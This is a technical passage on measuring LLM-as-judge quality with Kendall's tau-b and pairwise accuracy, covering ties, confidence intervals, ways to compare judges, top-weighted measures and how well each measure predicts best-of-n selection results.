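A judge's system-level tau depends heavily on which models are ranked. Even a tau of 0.8 or 0.9 doesn't guarantee that the judge can correctly rank nearly equal models, such as two versions of a developer's own model, and these are the comparisons developers mostly need.

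Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, tested this with several popular automatic evaluations of chat models. In one of them, AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The score is the model's win rate, which a later version adjusts for answer length. Xu and colleagues calculated tau-b between the automatic evaluations' rankings and Chatbot Arena's, first over all pairs of models and then only over pairs whose scores on the automatic evaluation differed by less than a set number of points.

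| Evaluation | All pairs | Under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 0.869 | 0.730 | 0.517 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.763 | 0.616 | 0.319 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 0.739 | 0.555 | 0.076 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.470 | 0.325 | 0.207 |

Recent papers typically report improvements of about two points on these evaluations. For length-adjusted AlpacaEval, the fall from 0.869 to 0.196 means that the share of pairs in the right order drops from about 93% to 60%. A two-point gain is therefore only weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

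The overall figure is high because most pairs of models in a typical table are easy to order. Suppose twenty models fall into five tiers of four, and a judge always orders models from different tiers correctly but orders those within a tier at random. Of the 190 pairs, 160 are between tiers and add 160 to C − D. The judge gets about half of the other 30 right, so they add nothing on average. The expected tau is 160/190 = 0.84, even though the judge can't order models within a tier. Adding more tiers of four would raise tau further without improving the judge.

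The same thing happens within a prompt. If one of eight responses is gibberish and the other seven are similar, a judge that can only spot the gibberish gets 7 of the 28 pairs right and guesses the other 21, so its expected tau-b is 0.25.

Xu and colleagues may have made their test unfairly hard by selecting pairs that the evaluation itself scored as nearly equal. Its ranking of such pairs is bound to be unreliable, and people may also find some of them equally good. Gao and colleagues instead selected pairs by the gap in human ratings and left out any whose 95% confidence intervals overlapped, so the human order was reasonably clear. Agreement still fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, tau dropped by about 0.25 for models within about 40 Arena points of each other. At a 40-point gap, people prefer the better model about 56% of the time.

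Selecting pairs by the human gap shows whether a judge can detect a difference of a given size, while selecting them by the judge's gap shows how much to trust a reported improvement of that size. Either subset may be small. Xu and colleagues left out some results on the WildBench evaluation that rested on fewer than 15 pairs.

WildBench compares each model with three opponents of different strengths. For models less than two points apart, its combined score had a tau of 0.455, while the scores against single opponents had a tau of zero or less. However, this result is based on only 21 models, and using several opponents brought no consistent gain on AlpacaEval when the total number of comparisons stayed the same.

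### How much one prompt can show

Tau-b on a single prompt is mostly noise. Four responses can be ordered in 24 ways, so a judge that orders them at random matches the gold ranking perfectly on about one prompt in 24 and scores 0.67 or better on about one in six. Over 500 prompts, it would get about 21 perfect scores by chance. Even a perfect score has a two-sided p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so no result on a single four-response prompt can be significant at the usual 5% level.

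If there are no ties and the judge's order is unrelated to the gold order, tau-b on n responses has an average of zero and a variance of

2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)).

To see where this comes from, give each pair +1 if it is concordant and −1 if it is discordant, so that the sum is C − D. Each value has a variance of 1, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the pairs were independent, that would be the variance of the sum. But pairs that share a response are related. Take three responses in gold order, 1, 2 and 3, and go through the six orders that the judge could give them:

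- The values of pairs (1, 2) and (1, 3) are equal in four orders and opposite in two, so their product averages 1/3.
- The product for (1, 3) and (2, 3) also averages 1/3.
- The product for (1, 2) and (2, 3) averages −1/3.

Each trio therefore adds 1/3 in total, which counts twice in the variance of a sum. There are n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 trios, so the variance of C − D is

n(n − 1)/2 + n(n − 1)(n − 2)/9 = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18.

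Dividing by the square of the number of pairs gives the formula above. The next table shows the resulting standard deviations and how many prompts are needed to reduce the average's 95% margin of error to 0.05.

| Responses | Pairs | Standard deviation of tau-b | If pairs were independent | Prompts for a margin of ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1,537 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 370 |
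| 8 | 28 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 129 |
| 16 | 120 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 53 |

These prompt counts are rough and often too low for real judges. A judge may be better on some prompts than on others, which adds to the spread, and ties leave fewer pairs to average over. Landesberg's judge tied about two thirds of the pairs it scored. Its average tau-b over 5,000 prompts with four responses each was 0.26, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.28. This implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 per prompt instead of 0.49. At 0.7, a margin of ±0.05 requires about 750 prompts.

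### Confidence intervals

The simplest confidence interval for a within-prompt average over M prompts uses s, the standard deviation of the per-prompt values. The standard error is s/√M, and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This method assumes that the prompts are independent. It needs no assumption about how the pairs within a prompt are related, because s already reflects any such relationship.

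Treating every pair as a separate observation gives a confidence interval that is much too narrow. Suppose a judge's tau-b averages 0.5 over 100 prompts with eight responses each, and its standard deviation across prompts is 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√100 = 0.04, for a margin of about ±0.08. Treating the 2,800 pairs as independent would instead give a standard error of √(1 − 0.5²)/√2,800 ≈ 0.016 and a margin of ±0.03. The p-value SciPy returns for a pooled list has a similar fault, because it treats responses to the same prompt as unrelated.

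Errors of this kind are common in AI evaluation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing that found that reported standard errors are 40% to 60% too small in typical evaluation pipelines. The description of the statistics library *evalci* (2026) cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) as showing that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated samples of the same item.

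The bootstrap is a more general method that also works for pooled and system-level tau-b. To apply it over prompts:

1. Draw M prompts at random from the M in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the responses to each drawn prompt together, with their gold and judge's scores.
3. Recalculate the within-prompt, pooled or system-level tau-b on this new set.
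4. Repeat at least 1,000 times and sort the results.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the 95% interval.

If prompts come in families, such as several paraphrases of one question or several questions about one document, step 1 should draw whole families. *A Calibrated Instrument* does this with paraphrases.

A bootstrap over prompts treats the set of models as fixed. This is appropriate for estimating how well a judge orders those particular models, but a league table will soon include new ones. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, compared bootstraps that resampled the input texts, the summarisation systems or both. They split a dataset in half, used one half to calculate a 95% interval for an automatic metric's Pearson correlation with human scores, and checked whether the interval contained the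 correlation in the other half, which had different texts and systems. On one dataset of news summaries, the system-level interval contained that correlation 68% of the time when they resampled only texts, 80% when they resampled only systems and 94% when they resampled both.

They took 95% as the target, which is slightly too strict. The correlation in the second half has its own sampling error, so an accurate 95% interval for the true value would contain that correlation only about 83% of the time. Against an 83% target, the intervals from resampling both may be a little too wide, but those from resampling only texts are still clearly too narrow.

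With few models, the confidence interval for tau can be very wide. For ROUGE-2, a widely used word-overlap metric, the system-level tau on 16 summarisation systems had a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric might have ordered anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs wrongly. With 58 systems on another dataset, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. More prompts can't make up for having too few models. But when the models are fixed and the number of judge calls is limited, Gao and colleagues found it better to use more prompts than to make more comparisons on each.

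Researchers sometimes use Fisher's transformation, a textbook method for correlations, to get an interval without resampling. It is a poor fit for a within-prompt average because that average is not itself a correlation. When Deutsch, Dror and Roth applied it to one, the intervals were so wide that they always contained the second half's value. Applying the transformation to each prompt before averaging is no better, because it turns a tau-b of 1 into infinity, and short lists produce many values of exactly 1.

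### Comparing two judges

Two judges that score the same responses tend to do poorly on the same prompts, so a comparison should pair their results by prompt. The data are then the M differences, one per prompt, of judge A's tau-b minus judge B's. If the 95% interval for the average difference excludes 0, the judges differ by more than chance would easily explain.

Suppose the averages over 400 prompts are 0.42 and 0.37, each judge has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, and their per-prompt values have a correlation of 0.6. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²)/√400 ≈ 0.035 for the difference, so the interval is 0.05 ± 0.07 and includes zero. The paired standard error is

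√(0.5² + 0.5² − 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5) / √400 ≈ 0.022.

The interval becomes 0.05 ± 0.04, which excludes zero. The same data can therefore show a difference that the overlapping separate intervals seem to rule out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that reducing noise this way when comparing language models can reveal differences several times smaller in controlled experiments. It also points out that a league table with one error bar per entry generally can't show all such comparisons, because the error depends on the pair.

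A paired bootstrap draws prompts as before but uses the same draw for both judges and records the difference between their tau-b values each time. This works at every level, including system-level tau-b, where there are no per-prompt values to subtract.

A permutation test checks more directly whether two judges are equally good. If they were, swapping their results on any prompt would make no difference on average. Each swap reverses the sign of that prompt's difference, so the researcher flips the signs at random many times. The p-value is the share of these trials in which the average difference is at least as far from zero as the real one. Deutsch, Dror and Roth tested a related version, which swaps the scores of individual summaries, by comparing a metric with a copy that ignored a random part of each summary. The permutation test detected that the copy was worse more often than the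 paired bootstrap did. Williams' test, long popular in machine translation, almost never detected it.

LLM judges also add noise, since they can give different scores when run again. Averaging the tau-b values of five runs gives a more precise estimate of how good a single run is. Averaging the five runs' scores before calculating tau-b evaluates a different judge, which takes five times as much compute and will often be better. Neither method reduces the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts.

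Comparing many judges also produces false positives. The 22 judges in IF-RewardBench form 231 pairs, so about twelve pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all the judges were equally good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons.

### Whether longer lists should count for more

Prompts often have different numbers of responses, or the same number but more gold ties. The plain average counts every prompt equally. The alternative is to add up the counts from all the prompts before dividing:

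(ΣC − ΣD) / √(ΣG × ΣJ).

This still uses only pairs within a prompt, so it avoids the problem with pooled scores. WMT counted concordant and discordant pairs across segments in much the same way in 2012, and *Discourse Structure in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2017) follows that scoring.

The two methods can give different results. If a judge has a tau-b of 1 on a prompt with four responses and 0 on a prompt with eight, and there are no ties, the plain average is 0.5. Adding the counts gives 6/34 ≈ 0.18, because the second prompt has 28 of the 34 pairs.

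Longer lists give more precise values, but precision grows more slowly than the number of pairs. By the variance formula, a tau-b from eight responses is 2.9 times as precise as one from four, although it uses 4.7 times as many pairs. If the judge's true ability also varies between prompts, the weights that give the most precise average are closer to equal. When that variation has a variance of 0.1, the best weight for the list of eight is 1.9 times the weight for the list of four, instead of 2.9 times.

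If the counts are added, a prompt on which the judge ties everything needs no special rule, because it increases ΣG without adding to the numerator. But adding the counts gives more weight to prompts with more untied pairs in the gold ranking, and these may be the prompts where quality varies most and judging is easiest.

For selection and training, equal weights are usually better because a user who sends a prompt gets one answer, no matter how many candidates the benchmark included. A large gap between the two results is worth investigating because it means the judge's performance changes with the length of the list or the number of ties.

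## Tau-b and accuracy on the same judgments

Most published tests of judges report accuracy, and some also report tau-b. Both are calculated from the same counts of pairs, so anyone with the counts can convert one into the other.

### The conversion

Half-credit accuracy, written a here, counts a judge tie on a gold-decided pair as half right:

a = (C + Tj/2) / G.

Since G = C + D + Tj, doubling a and subtracting 1 gives

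2a − 1 = (2C + Tj − G) / G = (C − D) / G.

Tau-b divides the same C − D by √(G × J), so

tau-b = (2a − 1) × √(G/J).

In the factor √(G/J), G is the number of pairs not tied in the gold ranking, and J is the number not tied by the judge. The factor is above 1 when the judge ties more pairs than are tied in the gold ranking, and below 1 when the judge ties fewer. Without ties it is 1, so tau-b equals 2a − 1.

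When results are averaged over prompts, tau-b and accuracy can rank judges differently even if the judges never tie, because the factor shrinks tau-b on prompts with many gold ties. Suppose one prompt has four responses and no gold ties, and another has one correct response and three wrong ones that tie in the gold ranking. Judge A orders all six pairs correctly on the first prompt and two of the three gold-decided pairs on the second. Judge B orders four of the six pairs correctly on the first prompt and all three gold-decided pairs on the second. Both have an average accuracy of 0.83, but A's mean tau-b is 0.62 and B's is 0.52.

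### Four accuracies from one set of scores

The worked example with responses P to T had seven concordant pairs, one discordant pair, one judge-only tie and one gold-only tie. Its tau-b was 0.67. Its accuracy depends on the tie rule:

| Rule | Calculation | Accuracy | Twice the accuracy minus 1 | Equivalent coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ties are wrong | 7/9 | 0.78 | 0.56 | WMT 2010 version of tau |
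| Judge ties are half right | 7.5/9 | 0.83 | 0.67 | Somers' D over gold-decided pairs |
| Judge ties are left out | 7/8 | 0.88 | 0.75 | Gamma |
| Tie-aware, over all pairs | 7/10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | None in common use |

Three of these accuracies are older coefficients on a different scale, and they have the same weaknesses.

Counting ties as wrong can make a judge look worse than a coin toss. *RMGAP* counts ties this way. On its pairs, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 43.8% when it graded responses one at a time and 58.2% when it ranked four responses together. Ties probably explain much of the lower score, since random guessing without ties would get about half the pairs right.

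Giving ties no credit also complicates comparisons between judging methods. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on long research reports and found that grades clustered at 80 and 85, which produced many ties. Qwen3-235B-Instruct chose the better of two reports 81% of the time when it compared them directly, but only 52.5% of the time when it graded them separately. Some of that gap is a real loss of ability and some comes from the scoring of ties, and giving ties half credit would separate the two.

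### Abstaining and guessing

Tau-b gives a judge more credit for leaving a pair tied than for guessing. To see how much more, suppose the gold ranking has no ties and the judge decides a share f of the N pairs, getting a share p of those right. Then C − D = (2p − 1)fN, G = N and J = fN, so

tau-b = (2p − 1)√f, while 2a − 1 = (2p − 1)f.

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.25, tau-b is 0.30 and 2a − 1 is 0.15. If the judge breaks its ties at random, it gets half of the previously tied pairs right on average. The expected value of C − D stays the same but J rises to N, so expected tau-b falls to 0.15. Expected half-credit accuracy stays at 0.575.

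The credit for abstaining can be large. Suppose a judge gives the best of eight responses a 9 and the other seven a 7. It orders seven of the 28 pairs, all correctly, and its tau-b is 7/√(28 × 7) = 0.50. A judge that never ties must order 21 of the 28 pairs correctly to match that. But a judge that gives the worst response a 5 and the rest a 7 also gets 0.50. In best-of-8 selection with ties broken at random, the first judge always picks the best response, while this last one picks it one time in seven, barely more often than the one in eight expected from a random choice.

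A judge with some idea about its tied pairs may still lower its tau-b by deciding them. If it would get a share q of them right, deciding them all changes tau-b from (2p − 1)√f to (2p − 1)f + (2q − 1)(1 − f). This is an improvement only if

2q − 1 > (2p − 1) × √f / (1 + √f).

For p = 0.8 and f = 0.25, tau-b improves only if q is above 0.60, while half-credit accuracy improves whenever q is above 0.50. The threshold for tau-b rises with p and f but never exceeds 0.75.

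Landesberg collected 3,662 pairs that a judge had tied when it graded responses separately, although their reference scores differed. When the judge compared the two responses directly, it chose one of them in 97.9% of cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%. In lists without gold ties, deciding such pairs would raise both tau-b and accuracy. But on the pairs with the closest reference scores, accuracy was 66.3%. A judge that was already right on 90% of its decided pairs could lower its tau-b by deciding those close pairs at that accuracy.

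Whether abstaining deserves extra credit depends on what happens to a tie. If an application sends tied responses to a person or a stronger judge, a tie is useful because a guess would hide the judge's uncertainty. Ties are also better than guesses in training that standardises scores within a group. In best-of-n selection, the program has to keep one response, so a tie for first place becomes a random choice and should get no more credit than a guess.

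An evaluator who wants tau-b without the bonus can break the judge's ties at random many times and average the results. When the gold ranking has no ties, this average approaches 2a − 1, so half-credit accuracy provides the same information with less work.

### Published results that disagree

Several papers from 2026 report both measures, and some of their judges look much better on one than on the other. *You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges on 495 questions about videos, each with four answers in a strict gold order. R1-Reward, a language model that compares answers in pairs, had an accuracy of 68.4% and a Kendall's tau of 0.496. Skywork-VL-Reward, a reward model that scores each answer, was six points more accurate, at 74.4%, but had almost the same tau, at 0.499.

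Without ties, tau equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so those accuracies would give taus of 0.368 and 0.488. The second is close to the published value and the first is far below it. The other judges follow the same pattern. Tau exceeds the no-ties value by at most 0.012 for the five that produce scores directly, and by 0.019 to 0.128 for the ten that compare pairs.

Ties in win counts are the likely explanation. Yang and colleagues gave each answer one point per win, so any cycle in a judge's verdicts produced tied scores. If their accuracy counts ties as errors, ties on about 10% of pairs would give R1-Reward a tau-b of 0.496. A cycle among four answers ties two or three of the six pairs, so cycles on a fifth to a third of the questions would be enough. Half credit for ties would not fit, because nearly half of all pairs would have to be tied. Yang and colleagues do not say which version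 of tau they used. Tau-a would also fit, with ties on about 13% of pairs, but tau-b is the default in common software.

The same reasoning can be applied to other tables. Write A for accuracy with judge ties counted as wrong. If the gold ranking has no ties, A = pf and tau-b = (2p − 1)√f. Eliminating p gives f + tau-b × √f = 2A, and therefore

√f = (√(tau-b² + 8A) − tau-b) / 2.

Three further tests provide suitable figures:

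- **Survey structure.** In LongJudgeBench, the long-form benchmark that Chen and colleagues released in June 2026, judges ranked four scientific surveys on each of 41 topics.
- **Report readability.** Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task*, describe a contest in which teams built judges for research reports. RSLIR is one of the teams.
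- **Criteria lists.** Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, had models write criteria for a question. A fixed judge then used the criteria to score eight responses, and the gold ranking came from criteria written by experts.

All three use tie-aware accuracy, which equals A when the gold ranking has no ties. The last three columns below are estimates from the formula.

| Test | Judge | Accuracy | Tau-b | Pairs tied | Accuracy on other pairs | Half-credit accuracy |
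|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video answers | R1-Reward | 0.684 | 0.496 | 10% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Video answers | Skywork-VL-Reward | 0.744 | 0.499 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Survey structure | Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 0.573 | 0.573 | 32% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Survey structure | Qwen3-Max | 0.707 | 0.431 | 1% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Report readability | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.442 | 0.322 | 37% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Report readability | RSLIR | 0.634 | 0.277 | 1% | 0.64 | 0.64 |
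| Criteria lists | RubricARM-8B | 0.313 | 0.212 | 52% | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Criteria lists | Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.401 | 0.124 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.55 |

In each test, the judge with more ties has much lower accuracy but a higher or nearly equal tau-b. The two judges' half-credit accuracies are within about two points of each other. Accuracy and tau-b therefore seem to disagree mostly because they treat ties differently, with little difference in how well the judges order responses.

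The contest entries support this reading. RSLIR added up weighted scores for many criteria and averaged two runs, which should leave almost no ties. SCUNLP identified ties as a major source of error and scored about twenty criteria separately to avoid them. It came first on readability by both accuracy and tau-b. A third team used a second set of scores only to break exact ties.

These estimates are rough because they treat an average over many prompts as if it were one long list and ignore gold ties. LongJudgeBench also counts a judge's failure to return a valid answer as an error in accuracy, so some of Qwen3-32B's apparent ties may be surveys that were too long for it. *GenRubric* leaves out prompts on which tau-b is undefined, which raises the average tau-b of judges that often give every response the same score. If those prompts counted as zero, RubricARM-8B would lose its lead in tau-b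 only if it gave constant scores on more than 40% of prompts, assuming Qwen3-4B-Base never did.

Chen and colleagues chose accuracy as LongJudgeBench's main measure because rank correlations do not suit all of its tasks. Some of the data consist of single pairs, and in one dataset the judge only decides whether an answer is correct. The choice of measure affects which judge comes first. On the four sets of results for which they report both measures, Qwen3-Max with reference material has a higher average accuracy than Qwen3-32B with scoring criteria and without thinking (0.675 against 0.577), but a lower tau-b (0.447 against 0.467).

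### Errors at the top of the list

Tau-b and pairwise accuracy both give every pair the same weight, so neither distinguishes an error at the top of the ranking from one at the bottom. Suppose the gold order, from best to worst, is W, X, Y, Z. A judge that swaps W and X and a judge that swaps Y and Z each get five of six pairs right, but only the second would pick the best response.

| Measure | W and X swapped | Y and Z swapped |
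|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Tau-b | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Weighted tau | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| AP correlation | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Exact-ranking accuracy | 0 | 0 |

Tau-b and accuracy at picking the best response can differ more on longer lists. A judge that ranks the best of eight responses first and the other seven in reverse order makes the right choice for best-of-8 selection, but it gets only 7 of the 28 pairs right, so its tau-b is −0.5.

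Weighted tau and AP correlation are compromises between tau-b and top-1 accuracy. They come from research on search engines, where, as *Weighting by Tying* (2023) explains, swapping two important documents should lower the score more than swapping two unimportant ones. Vigna's weighted tau uses the tau-b formula but multiplies each pair's contribution by a weight. In SciPy's default version, the weight is the sum of 1/rank for the two responses. The pair W and X has a weight of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, while Y and Z has 1/3 + 1/4 ≈ 0.58. The six weights add up to 6.25, so swapping W and X gives (6.25 − 2 × 1.5)/6.25 = 0.52. As in tau-b, a tied pair contributes zero to the numerator.

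AP correlation, which Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced, uses the share of responses above each response in the judge's list that really are better, starting from second place. It averages these shares, doubles the average and subtracts 1. If the gold order is W, X, Y, Z and the judge's order is X, W, Y, Z, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, so the result is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 0.33. An error near the top lowers the result more because each share there covers fewer responses. Swapping the two lists can change the result, so the evaluator must keep track of which one is gold. The original definition assumes that there are no ties.

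Another option, rank-biased overlap, compares the top one, top two, top three and so on of each list, with declining weights. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) sets the weights so that the top 10% of systems receive 75% of the total. This suits a long list of search systems better than a list of eight responses, where the top 10% is less than one response. Ties complicate the measure, and *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (2024) covers how to handle them.

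All these measures require a choice of weights, which can change how judges rank. An evaluator who only cares about the selected response can avoid that choice by using top-1 accuracy. Extra weight at the top is harder to justify for training on groups of responses, because the scores of poor responses also affect the model being trained.

Tau-b and top-1 accuracy also disagree in published results. In *GenRubric*, criteria written by GPT-5.2 gave a tau-b of 0.352 and a top-1 accuracy of 21.8%, while criteria from the much smaller GenRubric-4B gave 0.340 and 32.1%. Ties may account for part of the disagreement, because top-1 accuracy gives no credit if any response tied for first is not a gold best.

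Exact-ranking accuracy, the strictest measure, counts a prompt as correct only if the judge reproduces the whole gold order. Without ties, it is the share of prompts with a tau-b of 1. *DeepResearch RewardBench* reports it alongside top-1 accuracy. On the 33 sets of four reports, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3-235B-Instruct each picked the best report 26 times, but Qwen reproduced the full order 20 times and Gemini only 10. This is weak evidence that Qwen is better at ordering the remaining reports, because the sample is small and Gemini was slightly ahead on both measures in the 138 sets of three.

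Exact-ranking accuracy gives zero both to a judge that swaps two adjacent responses and to one that reverses the whole list. Eight responses can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so even a good judge would rarely get the order exactly right. Tau-b is more useful for lists of that length because it distinguishes small errors from large ones.

### Strengths of each measure

Accuracy is easier to understand than tau-b. Most readers know what "right on four pairs out of five" means, but a tau-b of 0.6 usually has to be explained. Accuracy also works when each prompt has only one pair, and it can include prompts on which the judge gives every response the same score.

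An advantage of tau-b is that unrelated scores give zero on average, however often the judge ties. When accuracy counts ties as wrong, unrelated scores get a lower accuracy the more often the judge ties. On survey content in LongJudgeBench, GPT-4o-mini had an accuracy of 0.28 without reference material or criteria, and GPT-5.2 had 0.23 with reference material. Both figures look far worse than guessing. But GPT-4o-mini had a tau-b of 0.01, so its scores were almost unrelated to the experts' ranking, while GPT-5.2 had a tau-b of −0.27, so it tended to reverse that ranking.

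Tau-b also uses the whole ranking, so it is more useful than top-1 accuracy when the lower places matter. Half-credit accuracy on the same lists uses the whole ranking too, and it also has a fixed chance level (0.5). The choice between tau-b and half-credit accuracy therefore depends on whether a judge should gain from leaving pairs tied and lose from separating responses that the gold ranking ties.

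## Which measure predicts selection and training results

A measure of a judge is most useful if it predicts the results of selecting responses or training models with that judge. Several studies have tested for such links. None of those described here compares tau-b with accuracy on the same judgments and checks which predicts the outcome better, so the evidence for either measure is indirect.

### Recovery

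The outcome of best-of-n selection can be expressed as recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of the best responses − quality of random choices).

Each quality is an average over prompts. Recovery is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for a judge that always picks the best response.

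In the earlier example, programs W, X, Y and Z passed 10, 7, 7 and 2 tests. A program chosen at random passes 6.5 on average. The judge tied W and X for first place, so the program it chooses passes 8.5 on average. Recovery is therefore (8.5 − 6.5)/(10 − 6.5) = 0.57. The judge's scores have a tau-b of 0.40.

Recovery is calculated by averaging over prompts before dividing, so a prompt whose responses are almost equally good has little effect on it, but that prompt counts as much as any other in an average of tau-b values. However, recovery requires gold scores with meaningful differences, which a ranking alone cannot provide.

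Landesberg works out what recovery should be in an idealised case. Suppose the qualities O of the responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is

S = ρO + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is independent noise with the same distribution and ρ is the within-prompt Pearson correlation. A response with score s then has an expected quality of ρs, so the expected quality of the highest-scored response is ρ times the expected highest score. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so the expected highest score equals the expected highest quality. Random choice has an average quality of 0, and recovery is therefore exactly ρ, however many responses there are.

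For normally distributed scores, a standard result gives tau = (2/π) × arcsin ρ, so recovery = sin(π × tau/2). A tau of 0.2 corresponds to a recovery of 31%, 0.4 to 59% and 0.6 to 81%. In this idealised case, tau-b, pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy would rank judges identically. They can rank real judges differently because real judges give some responses the same score and may make more errors at one end of the list than at the other.

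### A best-of-four test

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts with four responses each. Two responses came from the same Llama model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger Llama model. The judge graded each response from 0 to 100, and ties for the highest grade were broken at random.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
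|---|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson correlation | 0.47 | not given |
| Within-prompt Pearson correlation | 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.30 |
| Within-prompt tau-b | 0.26 | 0.24 to 0.28 |
| Half-credit accuracy | 55.2% | not given |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% | 30.9% to 32.3% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 18.9% to 23.3% |

The judge achieved about a fifth of the possible gain from selection. The within-prompt figures indicate its performance much better than the pooled correlation of 0.47, which on its own might lead a developer to expect a fairly good selector.

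Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different grades and tied 67% of pairs, and on 99% of prompts at least two responses shared the top grade. It probably tied so often because it gave most responses to a prompt nearly the same grade. The coarse scale doesn't fully explain the ties. In Landesberg's simulation, cutting a continuous scale to 20 values lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, and even with five values it was still 40.8%.

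These ties also inflate tau-b. Under the formula for the idealised case, a tau of 0.26 would mean a recovery of 40%, almost twice the real figure. Half-credit accuracy is not inflated by ties, and the same conversion gives 16%, which is too low but closer.

The published tau-b may be inflated for another reason. The gold ranking decided 84% of pairs and the judge 33.5%, so a half-credit accuracy of 55.2% corresponds to a tau-b of about 0.10 × √(0.84/0.335) ≈ 0.16 over all pairs together. The published figure, an average over prompts, was 0.26. Leaving out prompts on which the judge gave all four responses the same grade would produce a gap like this, but Landesberg does not explain how the average treats them.

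Tau-b was, however, more precise than recovery. Its margin of error was about 8% of its value, compared with about 10% for recovery, because it uses all six pairs from each prompt and not just the final choice. Recovery would need nearly twice as many prompts to reach the same relative precision, although this estimate is rough because the published intervals are rounded. With a small test set, tau-b may therefore show a difference between two judges that recovery does not.

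#### Five judges compared

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation for every judge, as the idealised case predicts. The pooled correlation overstated recovery by 11 to 23 points, but it ranked the five judges in the right order, while the within-prompt correlation swapped Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A measure can therefore misstate how good a judge is and still identify the best one. Five judges are too few to show which measure identifies the best judge more reliably, and Landesberg gives no tau-b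 values for them.

Within-prompt correlation also did not predict recovery well in some smaller tests. When GPT-4.1-mini chose among four responses from a single model, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was only 2.2%. That test had just 24 prompts, so the low recovery may be due to chance.

The mix of responses matters at least as much as the choice of measure. The dataset has a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt. Including it raised the main judge's pooled correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at distinguishing the other four. A benchmark with obviously bad responses will overstate any judge's value for choosing among similar ones, whichever measure it uses.

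#### The reference labels

Another language model probably assigned the "quality" scores in these results. Landesberg describes the reference labels only as scores released with an earlier evaluation project. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a dataset with matching prompts and the same five kinds of response, and GPT-5 provided the reference scores for it. If these are the same labels, a recovery of 21% means 21% of the possible gain in GPT-5's score, and people might have preferred different responses.

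Puzzlingly, Landesberg also names the same version of GPT-5 as both the main judge and the source of the labels. If both descriptions are right, GPT-4.1-mini agreed with GPT-5's earlier scores more closely than GPT-5 itself did. In a separate test on 40 prompts, GPT-5 reached a recovery of 79.8% when grading responses one at a time, nearly four times the 21% in the main result. Landesberg may have misdescribed either the judge or the labels. The difference between pooled and within-prompt agreement is still informative, but the 21% should not be quoted as a measurement of GPT-5.

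#### Comparing responses in pairs

Asking the judge to compare two responses directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, the share of ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and best-of-2 recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Five hundred easy pairs that include an unhelpful response somewhat inflate both recovery figures.

The improvement did not appear in a stricter best-of-4 test, in which the judge compared all six pairs of responses for each prompt. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with pairwise comparisons and 26.2% with separate grades, and GPT-5's was 68.6% and 79.8%. The pairwise comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens as the separate grades.

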